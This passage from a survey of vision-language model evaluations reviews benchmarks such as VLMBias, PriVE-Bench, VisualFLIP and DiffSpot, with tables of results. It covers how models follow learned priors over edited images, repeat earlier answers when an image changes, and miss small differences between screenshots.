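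*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) raises a further objection, that all tests of this kind assume VLMs can handle images that contradict what they have learned, which nobody has verified. A five-legged dog is unlike almost anything in the training data, so a model may misread the picture because it is unfamiliar, not because a prior overrides the image.

### What makes the error larger or smaller

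The clearest evidence that priors matter comes from adding the subject's name to the image or the question. When Vo and colleagues printed the name above the image, such as "Adidas" over a shoe with four stripes, mean accuracy fell from 17.1% to 12.6%. When they put it in the question instead ("the left Nike shoe"), the average accuracy of Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini fell from 18.4% to 13.7%. Neither change altered the relevant part of the picture, so the name must have strengthened the prior. The drops are modest, but accuracy was already low.

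Asking the models to be careful barely helped. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and rely on what is visible raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Telling them to locate each leg before counting raised their score on animals from 2.1% to 2.8%.

Removing the background had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of answers that matched the prior fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. The researchers took this as a sign that the background prompts the familiar answer. That is plausible, but their procedure also changed how easy the detail was to see. For animals, it included cropping the picture to the legs, which hides what the animal is and also removes clutter. Other errors rose from 7% of answers to 27%, which suggests that many models still could not count the parts once the prior had less influence.

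The clearest sign of this comes from a test with hints. The researchers gave two models an example of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, both labelled as verified, and told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3% because it mostly gave another wrong number instead. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, although a model could get many of these right by repeating the "five" from the example.

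Some models do find the extra leg. Moondream-2B and the Molmo models can mark each item's position in the image before they report a total. On the animals, Moondream-2B scored 74%, despite being much smaller than the commercial models, and Molmo-72B scored 90% when it used pointing. Even with pointing, Molmo-72B scored below 10% on the logos. Without pointing, larger open models did no better than smaller ones. Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected but wrong answer 53% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 68% of the time with 72 billion.

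Vo and colleagues also argue that resolution hardly matters, because mean accuracy rose only from 15.4% at 384 pixels to 18.3% at 1152. That claim is too strong for the small logos. A car badge may cover only a few visual tokens even in the largest version, and a Qwen model read the four-striped shoe correctly after a fourfold enlargement, so some of these errors depend on size.

### PriVE-Bench and the value of a second picture

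PriVE-Bench applies the same idea to more kinds of change. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) paired 722 original images with 1,469 edited versions in five domains: missing parts (a camel without its hump), counts, fashion logos, everyday objects in the wrong colour or form, and brain scans. For the scans, they replaced the tumour in one type of MRI image with the same region from another type, and asked whether the two parts of the image were consistent.

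Every question has a correct answer and a biased answer, the one a prior would suggest. The researchers sort each response into correct, biased or other, and define the prior-following error rate as

$$\text{PFER} = \frac{\text{number of biased answers}}{\text{number of scored answers}}.$$

This is the same idea as the last column of the VLMBias table and has the same limit, since it records which wrong answer a model gave but not why. The table below gives results in percent and changes in percentage points. The last two columns compare accuracy with accuracy on the edited image alone.

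| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | PFER, edited | Change with both images | Change with the better of crop and zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 | +7.8 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | +0.7 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | 66.2 | +10.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | 58.8 | +9.5 | −2.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8 | 27.5 | 68.6 | +4.4 | +0.5 |
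| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | 59.7 | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | 53.9 | −8.0 | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | 61.1 | +11.4 | −0.7 |

In almost all the errors on edited images, the models gave the answer that fits the familiar, unedited version. Counting was the hardest domain, with average accuracy falling from 83.1% on original images to 17.0% on edited ones. The brain scans are less informative because the models scored only 53.4% on them before any edit.

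The main experiment is deliberately hard, because the prompt states the relevant prior before asking the question and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes. Neither condition is usual in everyday use, so the results probably overstate how often priors mislead the same models there.

Showing the original next to the edited image helped seven of the eight models. Average accuracy on counting rose from 17.0% to 29.1%, since a changed count is easier to notice beside the normal one. Most answers were still wrong, partly because the model has to compare two images and then connect the difference to the question. But accuracy on missing parts fell from 52.8% to 35.4%. Sun and colleagues suggest that seeing the complete object may strengthen the expectation that the part is there.

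They also gave the models enlarged views of the relevant region. Enlarged views had fixed many errors about small objects in the previous section's studies. Here they helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but most open models got slightly worse. On counting, the zoomed view lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points, which is hard to explain if the only problem was that the detail was too small to see.

### When the edit registers but the answer stays the same

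*FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,799 questions about realistic pictures with one odd detail, such as a traffic light with red at the bottom. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 45.5%, while 100 undergraduates averaged 86.7%. The paper also looks at the probabilities behind the models' answers, which show how close a model came to giving a different answer.

For part of the benchmark, the researchers asked the same multiple-choice question about the edited picture and its normal version. The options were the odd detail, the normal detail, another wrong answer and "The correct answer is not listed". InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, each tested in two sizes, scored between 86% and 94% on normal pictures and between 34% and 44% on edited ones.

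For the cases that the models got wrong, the researchers then compared the probability of each option between the normal and edited pictures. In the edited version, the normal detail lost about 11 percentage points on average, and the odd detail gained considerably more than either of the other options. As an invented example, editing a picture of a traffic light might lower a model's probability for "red on top" from 90% to 79% and raise "red at the bottom" from 3% to 11%. The model still answers wrongly for the edited picture, but the edit has shifted probability toward the correct answer. If the model had only become less certain, the probability would have spread more evenly across the other options.

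This suggests that the models partly register the edit even when they answer wrongly. The figures are averages, so they don't show that this happens in every case, and a few pictures with large shifts could produce the same result. A small shift may also reflect a trace of the detail too weak to support a confident answer.

Reasoning at length rarely turned these partial signals into correct answers. Yin and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of all seven non-reasoning models they compared, by up to 8.2 points. They also tracked the probability of the correct option through the reasoning. In over 70% of failures, the model favoured the wrong option from the start and never switched. In most of the others, it first favoured the right answer, then switched after writing something false about the image.

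### How a prior and an image combine

If both the image and the prior affect the answer, one can measure how much each contributes. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, did this for eleven open models, mainly with pictures in which a whole object is unexpected, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They first asked each question without the image and kept only the items for which the model gave the expected answer. The gap between the model's raw scores for "parrot" and "eagle" at this point is the strength of the prior, $\pi$. They then showed the image at different levels of blur and noise and fitted

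$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model answers from the image, and $\tau$ is the clarity of the image, which is 1 for a clean picture and falls as blur or noise increases. The weights $a$ and $b$ measure how much clarity and the prior matter.

Both weights were reliably above zero in ten of the eleven models. For LLaVA-1.5, $b$ was 0.22, so each extra point of prior strength multiplies the odds of an answer from the image by about 0.8, which would lower odds of 3 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. The two effects add independently, so blur pushes a model towards its prior whether that prior is weak or strong. Together they explain only 3% to 10% of the variation between items, so they describe a tendency but can't predict a particular answer.

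Most of the image's influence comes from the unexpected object. Starting from a heavily blurred picture, restoring only the eagle raised the share of answers that followed the image by 10 to 35 points, while restoring an equal area elsewhere did little. Sharpening the object in a clean picture didn't help any of the nine models tested, and cropping to it lowered the share in eight of them. This fits the weak results for enlarged views in PriVE-Bench. A sharper or larger view helps when the evidence is degraded or small, but does little for a model that already has a clear view and answers from its prior.

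On clean images, the eleven models answered from the image between 64% and 82% of the time, far more often than the models in VLMBias did. The difference probably comes from the pictures. An eagle is a whole object with its own name, but a fifth leg looks like the other four and changes the answer only if the model counts it. Strong priors alone therefore don't explain the near-zero scores on five-legged animals, which seem to require weak visual evidence as well.

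### Newer models

Vo and colleagues later ran VLMBias on GPT-5 and Grok-4, both from 2025. Grok-4 scored 17.7%, slightly below o3. GPT-5 scored 30.7%, and more than half of its lead over o4-mini came from chess pieces, on which it scored 84.7%. It scored only 4.8% on animals.

Small open models still clearly show the original failure. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 197 matched pairs from VLMBias. The model answered 138 of the normal images correctly but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 it got right (95%), it gave the same answer after the edit, the pattern that the collapse rate is designed to measure.

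Vankadaru and DuTell included three models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Blur and noise still pushed all three towards their priors. When a crop contained the unexpected object, they answered from the image 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 30% to 51% for a random crop of the same size. These models use visual evidence that contradicts a prior when it is a whole object in plain view, but the result doesn't show whether they would count a dog's fifth leg.

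## Same question, edited image: VisualFLIP

Questions about a maze or a geometry diagram, unlike questions about a dog, have no familiar answer, so researchers can edit such pictures to reduce the influence of priors. In *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave each of 429 maths questions a second diagram that looked much like the first but led to a different answer, for instance because the points G and H had swapped places. The models kept their first answer in more than half of the cases.

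*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) turned the same idea into a general benchmark of 687 image pairs. Each pair has one question, and one small edit changes the correct answer. The model receives the two images in separate conversations, so it can't compare them. Imperial College London's project page lists how many pairs use each of the four kinds of edit.

| What the edit changes | Pairs | Examples |
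|---|---|---|
| A count | 146 | The number of tiger faces in a cluttered scene, the dots on a die |
| An attribute | 273 | The weight printed on an object, the slope of a line on a graph |
| A position | 150 | A maze path that now reaches a marker, the order in which a pencil line passes some shapes |
| A rule | 118 | The angle of a mirror in a laser diagram, the rule by which a robot sorts objects |

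### Building the pairs

Code drew 515 of the pairs from 13 hand-written templates. A template first produces a description of a scene, $s_o$, which lists the objects with their positions, labels and values. One program, the solver $A$, works out the correct answer from this description, and another, the renderer $R$, draws the picture. The edit $T$ then changes one fact in the description, and both programs run again:

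$$s_e = T(s_o), \qquad v_o = R(s_o), \quad v_e = R(s_e), \qquad y_o = A(s_o) \neq y_e = A(s_e).$$

Here $v$ is an image and $y$ is its correct answer, with $o$ for the original and $e$ for the edited image. If the scene is a shelf of five mugs, $T$ might add a sixth, which changes the answer to "How many mugs are on the shelf?" from 5 to 6. Since code draws both images, the edit is exact.

The other 172 pairs start from MathVision, a public set of maths contest problems with diagrams. A model can answer some of these from the text alone, so the researchers filtered them first. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer option $y$ with the real diagram, $P(y)$, and with random noise in its place, $P'(y)$. They then measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities were,

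$$D = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{P'(y)},$$

and dropped the problem if $D$ was 0.1 or less. Suppose a problem has five options and the model gives 80% to option B when it has the diagram. If it still gives B 70% when it has only noise, and spreads the rest evenly both times, $D$ is about 0.03 and the problem goes. If noise leaves it at 20% for every option, $D$ is about 0.83 and the problem stays.

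For each remaining problem, an AI model listed the objects that the question depends on, such as a tray holding an 8 kg weight, and a person checked and corrected the list. A model then planned the smallest edit that would change the answer, perhaps turning 8 kg into 4 kg, and worked out the new answer. An image generator made the edit, with instructions to change nothing else. The researchers checked the pairs by hand and dropped those with blur, visible seams or an unclear answer. They also dropped pairs that showed ceiling behaviour, which presumably means that nearly every model solved them. If so, the benchmark would be harder than an unfiltered sample of such puzzles.

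### From repeated answers to a collapse rate

Pair accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that gave the same answer twice from one that changed its answer to the wrong thing. The collapse rate (CR) does. If $\hat y_o$ and $\hat y_e$ are the model's answers to the two images and $\varnothing$ is a blank answer, then

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\text{pairs with at least one correct answer and } \hat y_o = \hat y_e \neq \varnothing}{\text{pairs with at least one correct answer}}.$$

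Pairs where the model answers incorrectly for both images don't count, because a model that can't do the task at all gives little evidence about whether it updates its answer when the image changes. Suppose a model answers the mug question for ten pairs, each with five mugs in the original picture and six in the edited one.

| Pairs | Answer for five mugs | Answer for six mugs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
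| 1–4 | 5 | 6 | Both right |
| 5–7 | 5 | 5 | One right, same answer: collapse |
| 8 | 5 | 7 | One right, different answers |
| 9 | blank | 6 | One right, one blank |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | Both wrong, so left out |

The model's pair accuracy is 4/10, or 40%. Nine pairs have at least one correct answer and three of them collapse, so the collapse rate is 3/9, or 33%.

Pair 9 shows a weakness in the measure. A blank usually means that the model ran out of tokens before it answered, and a blank never counts as a repeat. Models that often run out therefore get a lower collapse rate than they should, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

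The collapse rate also depends on the number of possible answers. A model that guesses blindly among $k$ options gets at least one image right with probability $(2k-1)/k^2$, and gives both images the same answer, correct for one of them, with probability $2/k^2$. Its expected collapse rate is therefore $2/(2k-1)$. That is 67% with two options, 22% with five and 1% with a hundred, so a low collapse rate alone doesn't prove that a model follows the evidence.

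### Results for 24 models

The researchers ran all 24 models in May 2026 with the same prompt, an instruction to put the answer on the first line and not write out any reasoning. GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3 ran with full hidden reasoning. The others ran at a low default setting, so some of them might do better with more reasoning.

The table covers the 19 models without image tools. The last two columns are approximate, calculated from the published scores. The share of pairs with exactly one image right is twice the gap between accuracy per image and pair accuracy. In the mug example, the model got 13 of 20 images right (65%) and its pair accuracy was 40%, so the share is 2 × (65 − 40) = 50%, or five pairs. It repeated its answer in three of those five.

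| Model | Pair accuracy (%) | Collapse rate (%) | Exactly one image right (% of pairs) | Same answer repeated (% of those) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 7.3 | 13 | 54 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2 | 6.8 | 14 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 5.8 | 12 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 10.1 | 18 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 72.1 | 7.8 | 19 | 37 |
| Seed 2.0 Mini | 68.6 | 11.8 | 23 | 47 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 59.7 | 10.2 | 20 | 41 |
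| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 13.1 | 29 | 39 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.5 | 18.4 | 30 | 51 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 51.0 | 9.6 | 28 | 27 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3 | 27.6 | 35 | 63 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6 | 2.9 | 26 | 7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 38.7 | 26.6 | 37 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.4 | 23.2 | 39 | 40 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.5 | 47.7 | 46 | 75 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.0 | 51.4 | 49 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 50.6 | 47 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.6 | 52.7 | 38 | 77 |
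| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2 | 53.0 | 39 | 66 |

The models with the highest pair accuracy mostly have low collapse rates, partly because a pair with two correct answers can't collapse. GPT-5.5 solved so many pairs that its collapse rate could not have exceeded 13%. When Gemini 3.5 Flash got only one image right, it repeated its answer about as often as GLM-4.6V did (54% and 55%), although Gemini solved more than twice as many pairs. The best models therefore fail on far fewer pairs, but they still often repeat an answer when they fail. The pairs they fail are probably harder, so the similar rates don't show that Gemini and GLM are equally prone to repeating answers.

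Models with similar accuracy can have different collapse rates, because a model can change its answer and still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o solved similar shares of the pairs, but GPT-4o's collapse rate was more than double Claude's. GPT-4o usually kept the same answer when the image changed, while Claude Opus 4.6 more often changed its answer and still got it wrong.

Kimi K2.6 has the lowest collapse rate, 2.9%, although it solved fewer than half the pairs. Its 7% in the last column is far below the 25% expected from a model choosing at random among the four wrong options of a five-option question. Some questions ask for a number or a word, which makes accidental repeats rarer, but many of Kimi's failures were probably blanks from answers it never finished. Its low collapse rate is therefore weak evidence that it follows the image closely.

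Models also differed in which edits they found hardest. Many mid-scoring models did worst on counting. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 43.2% of the count pairs and 74.0% of the attribute pairs, and Grok 4.3 solved 33.6% and 73.6%. The three best models solved about 85% of the count pairs but only 65% to 71% of the pairs that changed a position or a rule, and their collapse rates were highest on positions. On the code-drawn pairs, models collapsed most when tracing paths and connections and least on arithmetic, with a spread of more than 30 points across task types. A maze question requires a model to follow many short steps, and one changed wall is easy to miss.

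### Larger edits and irrelevant edits

If models repeat an answer because they miss the change, they should do so less often when the change is larger. Zhu and colleagues tested this on some of the templates by editing progressively more of the elements that determine the answer. For both counts and positions, collapse became less common as the edits grew.

This dose-response result fits a failure to notice small changes, but imprecise counting would produce it too. A model that only estimates the number of shapes may answer 12 for both 12 and 13 shapes, but it is unlikely to answer 12 for both 12 and 17, so the larger edit would change its answer even if it never counted accurately.

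A second control tests whether the models respond to the evidence or are simply unstable. For 140 pairs, VisualFLIP also includes an edit of similar size to a part of the image that doesn't affect the answer. A model that uses the evidence should change its answer after the relevant edit but not after the irrelevant one.

| Model | Answer changed after a critical edit (%) | Answer changed after an irrelevant edit (%) |
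|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81 | 40 |
| GLM-4.6V | 77 | 18 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 76 | 25 |

Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer almost only when it should have. GPT-5-mini also changed most of its answers after a critical edit, but it changed 40% of them when nothing relevant had changed in the image. Some of its apparent updates may therefore be random, which would also lower its collapse rate, because random changes make a model less likely to give the same answer twice. The control pairs are probably easier than average. Qwen3-VL-235B changed its answer on 76% of them but, judging by its collapse rate, on at most about two thirds of pairs across the whole benchmark.

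### When the first answer stays in the conversation

In everyday use, people often send both images in one conversation, for example when they upload a corrected chart. To test this case, the researchers ran a two-turn version in which the model answered the question about the original image, then received the edited image with the same question. They measured how often the second answer repeated the first.

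| Model | Pair accuracy, separate (%) | Pair accuracy, two turns (%) | Collapse rate, separate (%) | First answer repeated, two turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 76.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 69.1 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 52.1 | 13.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2 | 49.3 | 6.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 31.0 | 50.6 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3 | 27.7 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
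| Grok 4.3 | 52.5 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 36.5 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 59.7 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.5 | 19.9 | 47.7 | 56.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 38.7 | 15.0 | 26.6 | 57.5 |

The last two columns have different denominators, so Qwen3.6-Plus's rise from 6.8% to 39.2% isn't strictly comparable. But pair accuracy is defined the same way in both versions, and Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 80.2% to 49.3%. GLM-5V-Turbo fell even more, while Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. GPT-4o had fewer repeats and higher accuracy, a result so different from the others that it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

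Qwen3.6-Plus did best in the irrelevant-edit control, so it can evidently use the changed detail when it sees the second image alone. Its earlier answer seems to have interfered. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, found a stronger version of this effect. They let a model reason about one diagram, replaced it partway through with a similar diagram that has a different answer, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 88.8% on the new diagrams when it saw them from the start and 34.1% after a swap.

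The model recovered to 85.4% when the user sent the new image with a message asking it to look again. In VisualFLIP's second turn, the user only repeats the question, which may be why the first answer persisted there. Explicitly asking the model to re-examine the new image might remove much of the effect, but confirming this would require a test on the same pairs.

Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, used the same 800 image pairs to test what models reuse from earlier text. They kept the cases in which a model could answer correctly about each image on its own, then gave each of 16 models one image together with its own reasoning about the other. Deleting the sentences that described the other image raised accuracy by about 44 percentage points more than deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting only the old final answer made little difference on average.

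VisualFLIP's prompt forbids written reasoning, so the model has little more than a short answer to copy from the first turn. The two results are compatible if a model relies on detailed notes when it has them and on a short answer when it has nothing else.

Fan and colleagues also blocked five Qwen models from attending to their earlier reasoning while they worked out a new answer. This cut the share of old answers from 39.2% to 3.7% and raised the share of correct ones from 35.3% to 53.6%. The remaining answers, which matched neither image, rose from about 25% to about 43%.

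Text can mislead a model even when the image never changes. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, placed one false sentence about the picture, such as the wrong colour for a wall, at the start of a model's reasoning. Ten open models then recovered the right answer only 50% of the time on questions about photographs that they could answer unaided. A neutral sentence in the same place left 94% of answers correct. When a written description replaced the photograph, the models recovered the right answer 86% of the time despite the false sentence, so they are much better at checking a claim against text than against an image.

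### Zooming in, and training models to look

VisualFLIP tests five models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason. All five were trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so they can be compared directly with the original. The original's pair accuracy is 9.2%, and theirs ranges from 7.1% to 10.6%. The largest drop in collapse rate was about 10 points, from 53.0% to 42.6% for DeepEyesV2. In the two-turn version, all six models repeated their first answer between 76% and 94% of the time.

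The prompt may have given these models little chance to zoom, since it asked for an answer on the first line. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, give another reason to expect small gains. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to crop and zoom, and tested every stage of training with and without the tool. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. Training mainly reduced the errors that using the tool introduced, and the models corrected few of the errors they would have made without it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites three studies with this finding.

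Zhu and colleagues tried a different kind of training on the same 7B model. Besides the usual reward for correct answers, they rewarded the model when blurring the decisive region with noise changed its predictions, which should encourage it to depend on that region. Averaged equally over the four kinds of edit, the collapse rate fell from 48.8% for the original model to 44.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 42.6% with the extra reward. Pair accuracy rose from 8.5% to 12.2% and 13.7%, respectively. Most of the gain came from the ordinary reinforcement learning. They ran the experiment only once.

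Changing the training questions may work better than changing the reward. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, first trained models on geometry problems with a grey rectangle in place of every diagram. When tested with real diagrams, a 7B model still improved nearly four fifths as much as it does with normal training. Evidently, much of what a model learns from such problems doesn't depend on seeing the diagrams.

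They then built pairs of plots with labelled points and asked questions such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In one pair, that point's x-coordinate changes from −1 to 6 while it stays the lowest, so the same question has a different correct answer. Other pairs changed the image without changing the answer. After training on these, a 7B model's accuracy at finding and reading the right point rose from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots more crowded than any it had trained on. A model trained on the same questions with grey images gained essentially nothing at a matched point in training. This is strong evidence that models can learn to base their answers on the image, though so far only for coordinate plots.

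### What a repeated answer leaves open

Zhu and colleagues describe VisualFLIP as a test of behaviour. It can't show whether a model repeated an answer because of a prior, memorisation or a misperception.

The two image sources narrow this down a little. A model may have seen the public MathVision problems and their answers in training, but not the newly drawn mazes. If it relied on memory, it would give the original image's answer to both images more often than it gave the edited image's answer to both. The collapse rate counts these two cases together, so detecting the difference would require reporting them separately.

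AI models helped build the real-image pairs, so a model related to them may find those pairs easier or may share their blind spots. The researchers checked for editing errors only by eye and ran no annotator study, so it is unclear how many of the remaining mistakes come from flawed pairs.

The newest models in the VisualFLIP study are from the first half of 2026. Later models do well on some fine detail but still count badly in harder scenes. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about single images. Three people each answered every question correctly, and questions that current models found easy were removed. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, with 65.6%, even though one correct answer in three attempts was enough. It scored 83.4% on telling fine differences apart but only 27.5% on counting, which was still the highest counting score of the eight.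 GPT-5.5 had solved 85.6% of VisualFLIP's count pairs. The two counting scores aren't directly comparable, because *HumanSightBench* keeps only questions that models tend to fail, but a high score on VisualFLIP's generated scenes doesn't show that a model can count reliably elsewhere.

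## Spot the difference: DiffSpot, VDiff-Bench and VLM-SubtleBench

Each VisualFLIP question indicates which part of the image matters. For example, a question about the number of mugs on a shelf directs the model to the mugs. A software agent that compares two screenshots gets no such hint and has to find what changed, if anything did. Spot-the-difference tests measure this skill by showing a model both images together and asking how they differ.

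### One style property of one web page element

*DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) builds a spot-the-difference test from web pages. A browser draws a page from code, including CSS, which sets the style of each element, such as the colour of a button. The researchers changed one CSS property of one element, redrew the page and saved both versions as 1280×800 screenshots. Because they made the edit in code, they had an exact record of what changed, where and by how much, whereas people who label differences by eye tend to notice the striking ones and miss the rest.

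DiffSpot uses 13 kinds of edit, which the researchers call operators.

| Family | Operators |
|---|---|
| Text | Font weight, font size, letter spacing, line height, wording |
| Colour | Colour, opacity, direction of a colour gradient |
| Layout | Position, spacing, justify (how items spread out along a row) |
| Shape | Border colour, roundness of corners |

Each operator comes in three sizes. For corners and most other properties, an easy pair differs by three to five steps on a standard CSS scale, a medium pair by two and a hard pair by one. For wording, the size is the number of characters replaced, from five or more down to one. Letter spacing changes by 0.20, 0.12 or 0.06 of the font size, so the hard version moves neighbouring letters in 16-pixel text about one pixel closer together or further apart. DiffSpot has 100 pairs for each operator and size, which makes 3,900 changed pairs.

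An edit in the code may change nothing on the screen because another style rule overrides it, or it may change too much, as when a larger heading pushes the rest of the page down. The researchers therefore used the browser to find the edited element's bounding box, the rectangle it occupies, and kept a pair only if some pixels changed inside the box and none changed outside it. This filter gives stricter control than is possible with an image generator. It also removes edits that shift the rest of the page, which are probably easier to spot.

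The researchers also added 500 pairs that showed the same page twice, with no edit. The prompt told every model that a change "may have been made" and asked it to list all the differences it could see or report that there were none. A language model then judged whether the list included the real edit, accepting any wording that described the effect, such as "thicker text" for a heavier font. Two other judge models produced the same ranking, and the majority vote of three human reviewers agreed with 97.1% of a sample of 477 verdicts.

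### Finding changes without inventing them

The table gives each model's recall (the share of real changes found) and, in the last column, its specificity on the unchanged pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All changed pairs | Unchanged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5 | 38.9 | 22.7 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2 | 36.4 | 18.6 | 36.4 | 87.2 |
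| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5 | 32.5 | 18.2 | 34.4 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2 | 30.5 | 21.8 | 31.2 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8 | 30.5 | 12.2 | 30.5 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-397B | 45.1 | 31.5 | 13.7 | 30.1 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning | 30.1 | 17.3 | 10.5 | 19.3 | 98.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.5 | 17.6 | 9.3 | 17.1 | 75.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 17.0 | 10.9 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, reasoning | 16.5 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 9.7 | 77.8 |
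| Qwen3-VL-30B | 14.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 9.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 100.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but it missed about three in five changes. Every model found less than 23% of the hard ones. The study didn't test people, so it is unclear how much of this failure is specific to VLMs. Many people would probably also miss a one-pixel change in letter spacing.

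The last two models in the table got every unchanged pair right, but only because they rarely reported any difference. GLM-4.6V-Flash made the opposite error, reporting a difference in 24.2% of the identical pairs while finding only 17.1% of the real changes.

Most models fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends partly on their threshold for reporting a change. With a lower threshold, a model finds more real changes but also reports more false ones, so two models that perceive differences equally well can get different scores.

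DiffSpot's headline score combines the two columns into one accuracy figure. If $R$ is the recall on all changed pairs and $S$ the specificity, it is

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{3900\,R + 500\,S}{4400} \approx 0.89\,R + 0.11\,S.$$

The score weights real changes eight times as heavily as false reports, so Kimi K2.5 (42.2%) ranks above Claude Opus 4.7 (38.9%). That order could reverse in practice. Suppose a company compares 1,000 pages of its website before and after an update, and 100 have changed in ways like those in DiffSpot. At the rates in the table, Kimi K2.5 would find 36 of the changes and raise about 115 false alarms on the other 900 pages. Claude Opus 4.7 would find 31 and raise about 4 false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro would find 41 and raise 14.

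Even these figures leave out some false reports. A model that lists the real change along with three imaginary ones still gets full credit on DiffSpot, so extra guesses don't lower its score on a changed pair.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that only three models, all closed, find at least 30% of changes while keeping false reports to 5% or less: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. But in their figures, the open model Qwen3.5-VL-397B also meets both thresholds, finding 30.1% of changes with 3.4% false reports.

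Better perception can help a model find more changes without reporting many more false ones. When Qwen3-VL-235B reasoned before answering, it found 19.3% of the changes instead of 5.1%, and reported a difference in only 1.2% of the unchanged pairs. The 30-billion-parameter version found about as many changes with reasoning as without it, and reported slightly more differences that weren't there.

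### Why a bigger change isn't always easier to find

Edits that altered more pixels were generally no easier for the models to find. Across the 13 operators, the average number of altered pixels had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the average share of changes that the models found. The distance between the CLIP vectors of the two screenshots also had almost no correlation with that share (0.06).

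The kind of property mattered much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0% of the justify edits, which move whole rows of text. Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of the changes in wording, which a model can catch by reading both versions. The median model found only 4.0% of the changes in line height, and the best model found 26.7% of the changes in gradient direction, yet these edits alter more pixels than edits to wording or position.

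This is probably because the number of changed pixels doesn't measure how different the page looks. Increasing a paragraph's line spacing by a pixel or two changes the edges of nearly every letter, but the paragraph reads the same and looks almost the same. Replacing one word with another changes few pixels but gives the text a different meaning. The model can also easily describe a new word or a moved button, whereas people rarely write about line height.

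CLIP distance probably fails for a different reason. The distances for all 13 operators lie in a narrow range, so CLIP gives the two screenshots nearly the same vector regardless of the edit. The MMVP benchmark exploited the same weakness.

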